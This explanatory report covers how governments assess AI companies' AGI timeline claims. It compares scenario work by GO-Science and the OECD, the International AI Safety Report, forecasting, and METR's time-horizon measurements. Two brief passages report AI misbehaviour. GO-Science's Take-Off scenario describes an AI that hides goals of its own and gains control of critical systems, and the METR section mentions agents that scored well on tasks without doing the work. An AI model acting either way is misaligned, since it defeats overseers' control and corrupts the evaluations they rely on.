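# Independent assessments governments use to check industry AI timeline claims

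## What executives claim and what governments use to check it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. The heads of the leading AI companies say it is at most a few years away, and OpenAI's president believes his company has already reached it. Officials want independent assessments because these companies know more about their own systems than outsiders do and benefit when people believe them.

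Executives can gain from the claims they make about AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning about the speed of AI progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, admits that his company's work on AI risks has drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture (steering the rules of an industry to one's own advantage). None of this makes the warnings false. Amodei's essay argues for slowing AI down, which would be an unusual way to promote it, although Karpf notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow.

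Governments cannot wait to find out whose timeline is right. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to something like AGI in the same time. If a law takes four years to pass and AGI arrives in two, legislators should have started two years ago. If AGI is twenty years off, a law written now would regulate machines that nobody has seen. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

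No regulator settles the matter for officials either. When OpenAI's president made his claim in September 2026, Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. Officials instead have a loose collection of assessments from bodies outside the companies, which do not all address the same question.

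### One set of test results, three kinds of answer

A timeline claim is a statement that AI will reach a named level of capability by a given date or within a given period. Assessors respond to such claims in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know when AI will prepare a mid-sized company's annual accounts on its own, a job that takes an accountant 128 hours. The ministry has one series of test results. In January 2025, the best system could do bookkeeping jobs that take a person one hour. The best system could do two-hour jobs by July 2025, four-hour jobs by January 2026, and eight-hour jobs by July 2026.

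One analyst uses trend extrapolation, which extends a measured rate of improvement into the future on the assumption that it holds. The length of job the system can complete doubles every six months. Getting from 8 hours to the full job of 128 hours takes four doublings, so the system should reach it in two years, in July 2028.

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

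It also shows that an error in the doubling time moves the date much more than an error in the length of the job. If the analyst has misjudged the job and it really takes 256 hours, that adds one doubling, or six months. If the doubling time stretches from six months to twelve, the date moves out by two years, to July 2030. If it shrinks to four months, the date moves up to November 2027.

Another analyst makes a forecast, which gives a probability or a median date for a defined event and can be scored later. She looks at the same four numbers, but also considers that similar trends have slowed down and that preparing real accounts involves phoning clients about missing invoices, which the test leaves out. She gives a 35 per cent chance of success by July 2028 and a median date of December 2029, meaning she thinks success is as likely before that month as after it. Nobody can judge her right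 or wrong from this one event, but of a hundred events to which she gives 35 per cent, about 35 should happen.

Their colleague in the planning department writes scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans and usually don't assign them probabilities. In his first, the systems never progress beyond two-day jobs, and accountants keep working with better software. In his second, the trend continues and firms stop hiring juniors. In his third, AI systems begin to design their own successors and automate the accountant's whole job within a year. He then asks whether the ministry's plan to subsidise 5,000 trainee accountants makes sense in each.

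The ministry now has a growth rate, a date with a probability, and a range of possible futures, all from four numbers. These results don't contradict each other, but presenting one as another is misleading. For example, a press officer who announces that AI will do accountants' work by July 2028 is repeating the first analyst's calculation without the assumption it depends on.

Real documents also mix the forms. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five scenarios without likelihoods, but its introduction includes a growth figure from METR, a non-profit group that measures what AI systems can do. The software tasks that leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, is more confusing because it is presented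 as a scenario but also meant to be an accurate prediction. Many readers probably took the title as a forecast of the year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note in *AI 2027* that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 15 per cent, and 2029 and 2030 10 per cent each has 2027 as the most likely year, but their median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent.

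### What makes a claim checkable

An assessor can check a timeline claim only if it specifies a capability, a threshold, a probability and a date. This claim about the ministry's question specifies all four: "There is a 60 per cent chance that by 31 December 2029 an AI system will prepare the annual accounts of fifty mid-sized companies with no more errors than qualified accountants make." The capability is preparing accounts, the threshold is the accountants' error rate over fifty companies, and on 1 January 2030 anyone can look up what happened. Executives, like other people in interviews, rarely specify all four, and each omission gives them a way to deny later that they were wrong.

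Speakers who don't specify which capability they mean can choose one afterwards that fits their claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is surpassing humans "in domain after domain". Many domains fit this description, including mathematics, but without a list nobody can say in which domain humans would have to stay ahead for the claim to be wrong. The term "AGI" doesn't make such claims much more specific, because its meaning has shifted since only technical papers used it, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

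The threshold causes the most trouble because so many different levels share the same name. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) sets out three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the lowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At the middle level, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in certain domains. At the highest, it outperforms experts at virtually everything. The middle and highest levels would both count as AGI under the definition given at the start, but they are far apart. An AI that works as well as a typical employee but worse than a good specialist would reach only the middle level.

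Executives' claims cover the same range. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*. That sounds closest to the middle level. Amodei has written of AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", in an essay that Semafor summarised in January 2026. Both men talk about their version arriving in about two years, or a little more in Hassabis's case, so an official who records both claims as "AGI in two years" would lose most of the difference between them.

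The threshold also depends on reliability. METR's 12 hours is the length of task at which models succeed about half the time, and GO-Science warns that the figure does not apply to work in general. Bengio and colleagues, also in February 2026, estimated that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step jobs on their own) can reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour. The two figures may rest on different models, which would explain some of the gap. An executive can truthfully quote the 12 hours, but the half-hour figure will matter more to an employer who needs the job done properly every time.

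Some claims have no threshold. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes another account of the same briefing, in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had a legal use because an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on it, but Brockman said this was no longer so. He was commendably candid about how vague the term is, but without a threshold, no test result could show him to be mistaken.

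Leaving out the probability is the most common habit and probably the least deliberate. According to Semafor's summary of Amodei's January essay, transformative AI "could be two years away". "Could" fits a 5 per cent chance as well as a 95 per cent chance, and the sentence will still have been true if January 2028 passes without such an AI. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had moved to "likely", which is better, but he made the prediction conditional on the scaling laws, the observed pattern by which AI improves as developers use more computing power, continuing for another year or two. Conditions are reasonable, but they make a prediction harder to check, because if the AI fails to appear, somebody has to establish whether the pattern broke or the prediction was wrong.

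A timeline claim also needs a date. In a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people, but he neither dates nor defines superintelligence in the passages quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Executives more often give a period than no date at all, but a period needs a starting point. Without one, a speaker could say "five years" every year and never be wrong. Hassabis's "two to three years" runs out in October 2029 only if someone has recorded that he said it in October 2026. His earlier figure was three to five years, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) recalls, so his estimate has at least been getting shorter.

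A predicted date can also be missed for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's judgment. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down deliberately, and Landymore reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. If AGI arrives late, the executives who named an early date may say, perhaps correctly, that they were right about the technology but the industry slowed down. GO-Science deals with a version of this problem by leaving UK government action out of its scenarios, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

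A claim that fails on all four counts may still be true, and a minister may be wise to act on it. But an assessor has to fill in the missing parts before checking it, and the executive can then reply that he meant something else.

### Who does the checking

Eight kinds of body supply governments with assessments.

- An international expert panel sums up the published research for many governments at once, as Bengio and colleagues do with guidance from over 100 experts, under a mandate that world leaders gave at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.
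- A government foresight office, such as GO-Science, writes scenarios for other departments to plan against.
- A testing institute runs trials on the companies' own models; Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US Commerce Department has a testing centre of its own.
- A non-profit measurement group, such as METR or Epoch AI, tracks how fast particular quantities grow.
- A forecasting panel collects probabilities from specialists, or from people with a good record of prediction, and combines them.
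- An intelligence agency judges how far other countries have got, partly from secret sources.
- A legislature takes evidence from witnesses and has research staff who brief its members.
- A think tank, or a small group of outside researchers like the one behind *AI 2027*, writes for officials without holding any office.

The eight kinds of assessor rely on each other a good deal, so they do not provide eight separate opinions. AISI helped GO-Science with its scenarios and shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed that report before publication.

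The sources disagree first about whether anyone can predict when AGI will arrive. The Government Office for Science thinks nobody can, at least not usefully. It argues that under deep uncertainty, where people do not know even the range of possible outcomes, neither more data nor more calculation will produce a sound probability, and it treats the likelihood of its scenarios as out of scope. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree. They call their own task impossible and compare it to predicting the course of a third world war, but they attempt it because they find most claims about the future "frustratingly vague" and because concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. Bengio and colleagues take a position between these two. They call the pace of progress hard to predict and consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue or speed up dramatically,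 but they also draw on the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts.

Both approaches have drawbacks. GO-Science's scenarios for 2030 range from a slowdown to a take-off, so they would cover the outcome whether Hassabis turned out to be exactly right or wrong by decades. A department can use them to decide what to prepare for, but not how much to spend on each possibility. A treasury can put the forecaster's 35 per cent into a budget, but there may be very little evidence behind it. Only an assessor who gives a date or a probability can contradict an executive outright, and several of the bodies closest to government have decided to give neither. Their reasons therefore come before the measured trends and the forecasts.

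## Scenarios without probabilities: the International AI Safety Report, the OECD and the UK Government Office for Science

The case against putting a date on AGI rests on the difference between risk and uncertainty. A fire insurer faces risk because it can't tell whose house will burn down next year, but knows roughly how many will from records of millions of houses. Nobody has such records for AGI, because even if OpenAI's president is right that it has arrived, that is only one case. The Government Office for Science treats the future of AI as uncertain in this sense, and holds that more data cannot turn the uncertainty into risk.

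The evidence in the same document strengthens the case. GO-Science writes that AGI could arrive before 2030 if developers can scale up and refine current techniques fast enough. That might happen if models keep improving when given more computing power to work through each problem. Someone might also find a good way to train models on work that is hard to mark, such as designing experiments, or skill at easily marked work like coding might carry over to such work. But AGI could also arrive well after 2030 if the transformer (the design underlying today's models) has fundamental limits and developers need something new. A forecaster who wants a date therefore has to estimate how long it would take to invent something nobody can yet describe, and past inventions are at best a loose guide to that.

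A probability can also narrow people's thinking. An official who hears that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 may read this as "probably not" and move on, although a 30 per cent chance of mass unemployment surely deserves a plan. GO-Science wants policymakers to look beyond what most people currently expect, and a single date discourages them from doing so.

### The International AI Safety Report

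The *International AI Safety Report* reaches a similar position by a more technical method. Leaders at Bletchley Park asked for it as a shared evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task. It makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write it and have full discretion over its content. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gives technical feedback only. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

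The first edition, published in January 2025, described experts as divided over whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judge that events have largely matched the rapid trajectories described in the first. They also added OECD scenarios and some outside forecasts to give policymakers a clearer idea of the range of outcomes.

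In their chapter on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues are most confident about the inputs to AI development. The computing power ("compute") used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and they find no hard limit that would stop this before about 2030. Chip production could support training runs 100,000 times larger than the one for GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, which is ten times more than current growth requires. The largest runs in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, and American construction plans can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts. Developers have nearly used up the good text on the public internet, but images, video and AI-written text could make up for it. AI-written text works best in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Where answers are hard to check, errors may build up from one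 generation of models to the next.

The chapter gives two figures for the growth in compute. Its opening summary gives 125-fold growth by 2030, and the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Both seem to assume that compute grows fivefold each year, which makes 125-fold growth over three years (5 × 5 × 5) and 3,125-fold over five. The figures probably differ only in when the counting starts.

Better algorithms multiply the effect of the compute, and the estimates for them are much looser. Bengio and colleagues cite a gain in efficiency of about threefold a year, but the data can't rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years the difference becomes enormous:

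total growth = (growth in compute per year × growth in efficiency per year)^years

With twofold gains in efficiency, this comes to (5 × 2)⁴, or 10,000. With sixfold gains it comes to (5 × 6)⁴, or 810,000. Two analysts who agree about everything except this one number will be 81-fold apart by 2030. (The chapter itself mentions a saving in compute of only 10 to 100-fold from algorithms by 2030, even at the upper end. That fits two or threefold gains a year better than sixfold.)

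Even perfect knowledge of the inputs would leave the abilities of AI in 2030 uncertain. Scaling laws relate compute to technical measures of performance. They have held up well, from small research models to the largest commercial ones, but they don't predict whether people will find a model useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Some abilities also appear suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and nobody could have predicted that from computing power.

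Future investment is another unknown, and Bengio and colleagues name it as a major reason why AI's future capabilities are uncertain. They put the compute cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. An engineering estimate of how many chips a factory could make in 2029 does not establish whether investors will still want to pay for them.

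The chapter reports "little expert consensus" on where all this will lead. Experts disagree about whether progress in mathematics and programming will spread to other work, and about how much AI will speed up AI research. Bengio and colleagues warn policymakers against underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and against overreacting to technical advances that may never have a practical use. They conclude that planning for several scenarios is essential.

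### The OECD's four scenarios

The scenarios in that chapter come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios built from published research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. The working paper does not give the OECD's official view. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios and judge the evidence too weak to discount any of them. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict.

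In the "progress stalls" scenario, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up, and people have to write detailed prompts and review the results. Their memory amounts to keeping notes. Hobbs and colleagues compare the stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because flying faster was impractical.

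If progress slows instead, AI becomes a useful assistant. It can reason like a researcher about well-structured problems in science and mathematics, and it can do tasks that would take a person hours or days if they involve using a computer or simple interactions with people. Someone still has to define the task clearly and check the important decisions. These systems are poor at learning new skills once they are in use, and robots work mainly in controlled places such as warehouses. The historical comparison is antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s once researchers had found the easy ones.

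In the "Progress continues" scenario, AI does many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. People set the general direction and the limits, and the AI does the rest, including much of the contact with clients or colleagues. It learns on the job to some extent but still handles complicated real-world situations badly.

In the fastest scenario, called "progress accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. It pursues broad strategic goals and adjusts them as circumstances change. Robots handle complex tasks in many industries but mostly remain worse than people at physical work. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variations on each scenario, and treat AGI and superintelligence as variations on this one.

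The paper is more concrete than most scenario work because it gives task lengths for its scenarios. For "progress stalls", Hobbs and colleagues took the length of task that AI could complete 50 per cent of the time, doubled it once, and assumed that it would stay there. For "progress slows", they assumed that each doubling would take 30 per cent longer than before. Under these assumptions, AI in mid-2030 can do 4-hour software tasks if progress stalls and 2-day tasks if it slows.

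These numbers vary enormously between kinds of work. The slowed AI answers scientific questions that would take an expert more than a month, but on real websites it manages only tasks of about an hour. An executive could cite the first result to announce AGI and a sceptic could cite the second to dispute it, even though both results describe the same AI in the same year. This is a good argument against a single arrival date, and it doesn't depend on any theory of deep uncertainty.

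The numbers also make errors in the scenarios easier to find. METR's figure for software tasks, which GO-Science quotes, had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper. That is three times the task length that Hobbs and colleagues gave for a stall in 2030. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than they described.

### How GO-Science chose its scenarios in 2023

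The Government Office for Science published *AI 2030 Scenarios* in April 2025, but the report is dated January 2024, and officials prepared the scenarios quickly in 2023 for the Bletchley summit. They consulted over 70 experts from universities, industry and government.

The team first listed 27 unknowns about the future of AI, such as whether it would improve itself or how much businesses would use it. They grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter a great deal and could go either way: how capable AI is, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each one they wrote down two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 (2⁵) possible worlds.

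The team compared every outcome with every other outcome and discarded the many worlds whose combinations seemed implausible or incoherent. For example, experts thought heavy use of AI fitted better with safe AI than with unsafe AI, because people and businesses are more likely to use a system they trust. Thirteen worlds remained. The experts then voted, which left the five "deemed to be sufficiently diverse and interesting".

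That phrase doesn't mention likelihood, so a scenario could survive the vote because it would alarm officials in a useful way. GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely pleasant future, because it wanted to test policies against difficulties. The set therefore shows futures that a group of experts found plausible and thought officials should practise on, not what 70 experts expected to happen.

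In the first of the five scenarios, volunteers release powerful open-source AI, and accidents and attacks follow. In the second, narrower AI takes over jobs, and in the third, criminals exploit the wide availability of moderately capable systems. In the fourth, a large company launches a service "badged as AGI", and the evidence seems to support the label. In the fifth, "AI Disappoints", AI falls short of expectations. Some of the experts found the AGI scenario implausible by 2030, while others thought it plausible enough to be worth planning for. GO-Science recorded this disagreement and kept the scenario.

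### The June 2026 rewrite

GO-Science kept the method but rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them. There are now six critical uncertainties, because reviewers pointed out that the old heading for use conflated how widely people use AI with whether it takes their jobs. Job losses ("labour displacement") now have their own heading. The new set also includes one fairly hopeful scenario.

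The five scenarios follow three trajectories for what AI can do, which match the three levels of capability that GO-Science sets out for 2030.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | As good as most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
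| Progress takes off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

The AI is almost the same in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. In Slow Burn, few organisations trust it with much, and it adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, AI that anyone can download has nearly caught up with the leading companies' models, which benefits both businesses and criminals.

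The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both score 3 out of 5 for capability, and GO-Science describes their AI in nearly identical words. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, wages rise and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, companies hand whole projects to AI, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs find new ones. If GO-Science is right, a finance ministry that knew exactly what AI would be able to do in 2030 would still not know which of these economies to expect, so the date when AI reaches a given capability may not be the one governments need.

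In GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks "from 2029 onwards". In its Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, also "from 2029 onwards". The AI in Take-Off has also learned to hide goals of its own and has gained control of critical systems. GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is.

GO-Science also tells policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no precise, agreed definition and AI could transform society well before it reaches that threshold. GO-Science itself uses two definitions. Its glossary defines AGI as human-level performance or better on most cognitive tasks, while its evidence chapter requires AI to do any cognitive task a person can. Three of the five scenarios reach AGI by 2030 under the glossary's definition, but probably only Take-Off does under the stricter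 one.

Three of the five GO-Science scenarios include AGI, but this should not be read as a 60 per cent chance. Hobbs and colleagues looked at much the same evidence and included AGI in only one of their four scenarios, which by the same reasoning would make the chance 25 per cent. The difference comes mainly from how each team divided possible futures into scenarios. If GO-Science had written a second take-off scenario in which everything went well, the share would have risen to four out of six without any change in the world.

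### How the floor rose

The slowest scenario in each set shows the least progress GO-Science thought worth planning for. In "AI Disappoints", the slowest of the 2023 set, AI in 2030 still struggles with complex reasoning and other multi-step tasks. It makes factual mistakes and usually needs close supervision. The only companies using partly independent AI agents are those that have overcome a series of practical obstacles. Investors lose patience and move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing.

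Slow Burn replaced it in 2026. Even in this scenario, the slowest of the five, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it completes tasks that would take an experienced person days. It works about as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks. Groups of AI agents plan, delegate and check each other's work, and people step in occasionally. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and coming up with original ideas.

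Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, but the same score can represent different levels of capability because GO-Science scores it relative to the present. Even a 1 now means AI that is substantially better than the AI of 2026. The 2023 scenario about criminals and moderately capable AI scored 3, but its successor scores 1 because GO-Science now uses it to represent a slowdown.

Some of this rise was bound to happen. AI seldom gets worse, so a scenario for 2030 written in 2026 has to start from what AI can already do. Models were already completing half-day software tasks about half the time, so GO-Science could hardly have kept a scenario in which AI fails at multi-step jobs in 2030. The rise therefore doesn't show that AGI is close. The top of the range moved much less, since the 2023 team already allowed for an early form of AGI that could improve itself and set its own goals.

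But it does weaken the claim that more data can't resolve the uncertainty. Between 2023 and 2026, data led GO-Science to drop the bottom of its own range. It now describes AI as "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", which is a probability judgment without a number. Uncertainty about AI seems to be deep in the sense that nobody can calculate it properly today, but evidence can still reduce it.

The OECD paper, by Hobbs and colleagues, includes a scenario in which AI stops improving, whereas AI improves in all five of GO-Science's futures. GO-Science's slowest trajectory resembles the OECD's "progress slows" scenario, and both compare AI to an assistant. The OECD paper used information up to October 2025 and GO-Science published in June 2026, so later evidence may explain why GO-Science left out a stall. Its purpose may also explain this, since a stall would give government departments less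 to prepare for.

### Can officials plan without probabilities?

Critics can fairly object that this approach doesn't hold executives to account for their predictions, because some scenario will look roughly right whatever happens by 2030. A minister can't learn from GO-Science's scenarios whether to believe Amodei.

The objection goes slightly too far, because a set of plausible futures does contradict claims of certainty. If a slowdown is plausible, an executive who says that AGI will definitely arrive by 2030 has overstated the evidence. The scenarios also count slightly against the earliest dates, because even Take-Off puts the decisive threshold in 2029, not 2028, although GO-Science doesn't claim that an earlier arrival is impossible. But most executives hedge, and the scenarios are useless for checking hedged claims, because "plausible" is no more precise than "could".

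Defenders of scenarios reply that governments need plans that hold up whether the executives are right or wrong, and can make such plans without contradicting the executives or assigning probabilities. GO-Science advises departments to test each policy against all five scenarios, find out where it fails, and give priority to actions that make sense in several of them. This works well for many policies. If a ministry can spend £2 million on monthly graduate hiring figures that would be useful in every scenario, it should buy them whatever the odds of the Take-Off scenario.

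Policies that survive every scenario tend to be the easy ones. From its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science drew up a list of "low regret" measures, which a government would be unlikely to regret in any of the futures. These were reducing bias in AI, improving people's skills in using it, and strengthening international collaboration. Ministers would be unlikely to oppose any of these, even without scenarios. The office put the harder questions on a separate list of choices and trade-offs, including whether the public should have open access to powerful models and whether to slow development so that regulators can keep up. The right answers to those questions differ from one future to another, so it matters how likely each future is.

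A made-up case shows where the method stops working. Suppose a labour ministry can set up a £1 billion fund now for workers who may lose their jobs to AI. If job losses are heavy, as in Transformation Economy or Take-Off, having the fund ready will save the country £4 billion. If they are light, the money is wasted. The fund is worth setting up when the chance of heavy losses is above a certain level:

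break-even probability = cost ÷ saving = £1 billion ÷ £4 billion = 25 per cent

No single choice is best in all five scenarios, so the ministry can't decide on the fund just by testing it against them. If the ministry rejects the fund, it is acting as though the chance were below 25 per cent, even if nobody states a probability.

One rule for deciding without probabilities is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. If the ministry sets up the fund and job losses are light, it regrets the £1 billion cost. If it does nothing and job losses are heavy, it regrets £3 billion, which is the saving it missed minus the cost of the fund. Under this rule, it should set up the fund. The answer would be the same if heavy job losses had a 2 per cent chance, even though the fund would then lose £920 million on average.

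The rule also gives whoever chooses the scenarios great influence over the result. The fund would have looked like pure waste if the set had contained only Slow Burn and Augmented Growth. Adding a catastrophe ten times as expensive as Transformation Economy would have justified far more spending, however remote the catastrophe. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include is a rough judgment of probability. In 2023 that decision came partly from a vote on which scenarios were diverse and interesting. Departments make similar judgments when they use the set. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, dropped both slow scenarios when it adapted the 2026 set because it took advanced AI as given.

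The defenders are therefore right about measures that are cheap or easy to reverse, but wrong about expensive commitments that are worthwhile in only some of the futures. A government that takes AGI seriously will face quite a few such commitments. Still, the ministry in the example doesn't need a date. It only has to judge whether the chance of heavy job losses is above 25 per cent, because it should set up the fund whether the chance is 40 per cent or 60 per cent. People who disagree about nearly everything else might agree on that judgement.

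The ministry can also revise its judgment as evidence comes in. GO-Science tells departments to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards and what they would need to measure. Bengio and colleagues suggest watching how AI performs on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve, and whether AI gains new kinds of ability.

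## Extrapolating measured trends: METR and Epoch AI data in government documents

A ministry that has to judge whether heavy job losses are likely needs evidence that doesn't come from the companies selling AI. The best such evidence is probably how fast AI has improved so far. Anyone with an account can test a public model, and a tester who gives the same tasks to each new model for several years can calculate a rate of improvement. Trend extrapolation uses that rate to estimate when AI will reach a given capability, and officials can compare that date with an executive's prediction.

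Supporters of this method argue that every timeline claim implies a rate of progress, which officials can compare with the measured rate. They can make this argument without believing that trends last for ever. An executive whose date requires AI to improve three times as fast as it ever has should explain what will change, while sceptics should explain what will slow AI down if the date requires only the usual rate.

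METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. The *AI 2027* team has called it the best benchmark now available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time because a test score of 70 per cent is little help in judging which jobs the model could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

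METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that each have complete instructions and a result that a program can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, so one slow worker affects the result less than in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

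The models then attempt the same tasks. METR turns each model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it run programs and use other tools, and gives it six attempts at every task. Staff look for and rescore runs in which the agent scored well without doing the work.

METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 per cent success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step, the curve is:

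probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent.

If k is 1, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 12-hour horizon then has odds of 1 to 1 on 12-hour tasks, 2 to 1 on six-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on three-hour tasks. An employer who wanted a 99 per cent success rate could rely on it only for tasks of about seven minutes or less.

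METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. To those who think 50 per cent is too lenient, METR responds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects the same at higher levels. If that is right, models would reach a given horizon later under a stricter standard, but the horizon would still grow at about the same rate.

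The 50 per cent success rate is also an average across tasks, some of which the model completes much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can identify the tasks in the first group could get much more reliable work from the model than the 50 per cent figure suggests.

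### The series since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks and results for models going back to 2019, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR released new estimates from 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time now depended heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
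|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run doubling time stayed at seven months, partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. The recent pace was much faster, and outsiders had already noticed something similar. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024.

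Some of the January change came from the tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and an early GPT-4's fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better, but admits that its slightly different mix of difficulty leads to a slightly different trend.

METR was also running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. In February 2026, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the collection had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. According to the same post, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.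 When models solve most of the hardest tasks, the collection can no longer separate strong models from even stronger ones. In May, when METR added an even stronger model, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR replaced the test in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

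The models did far worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

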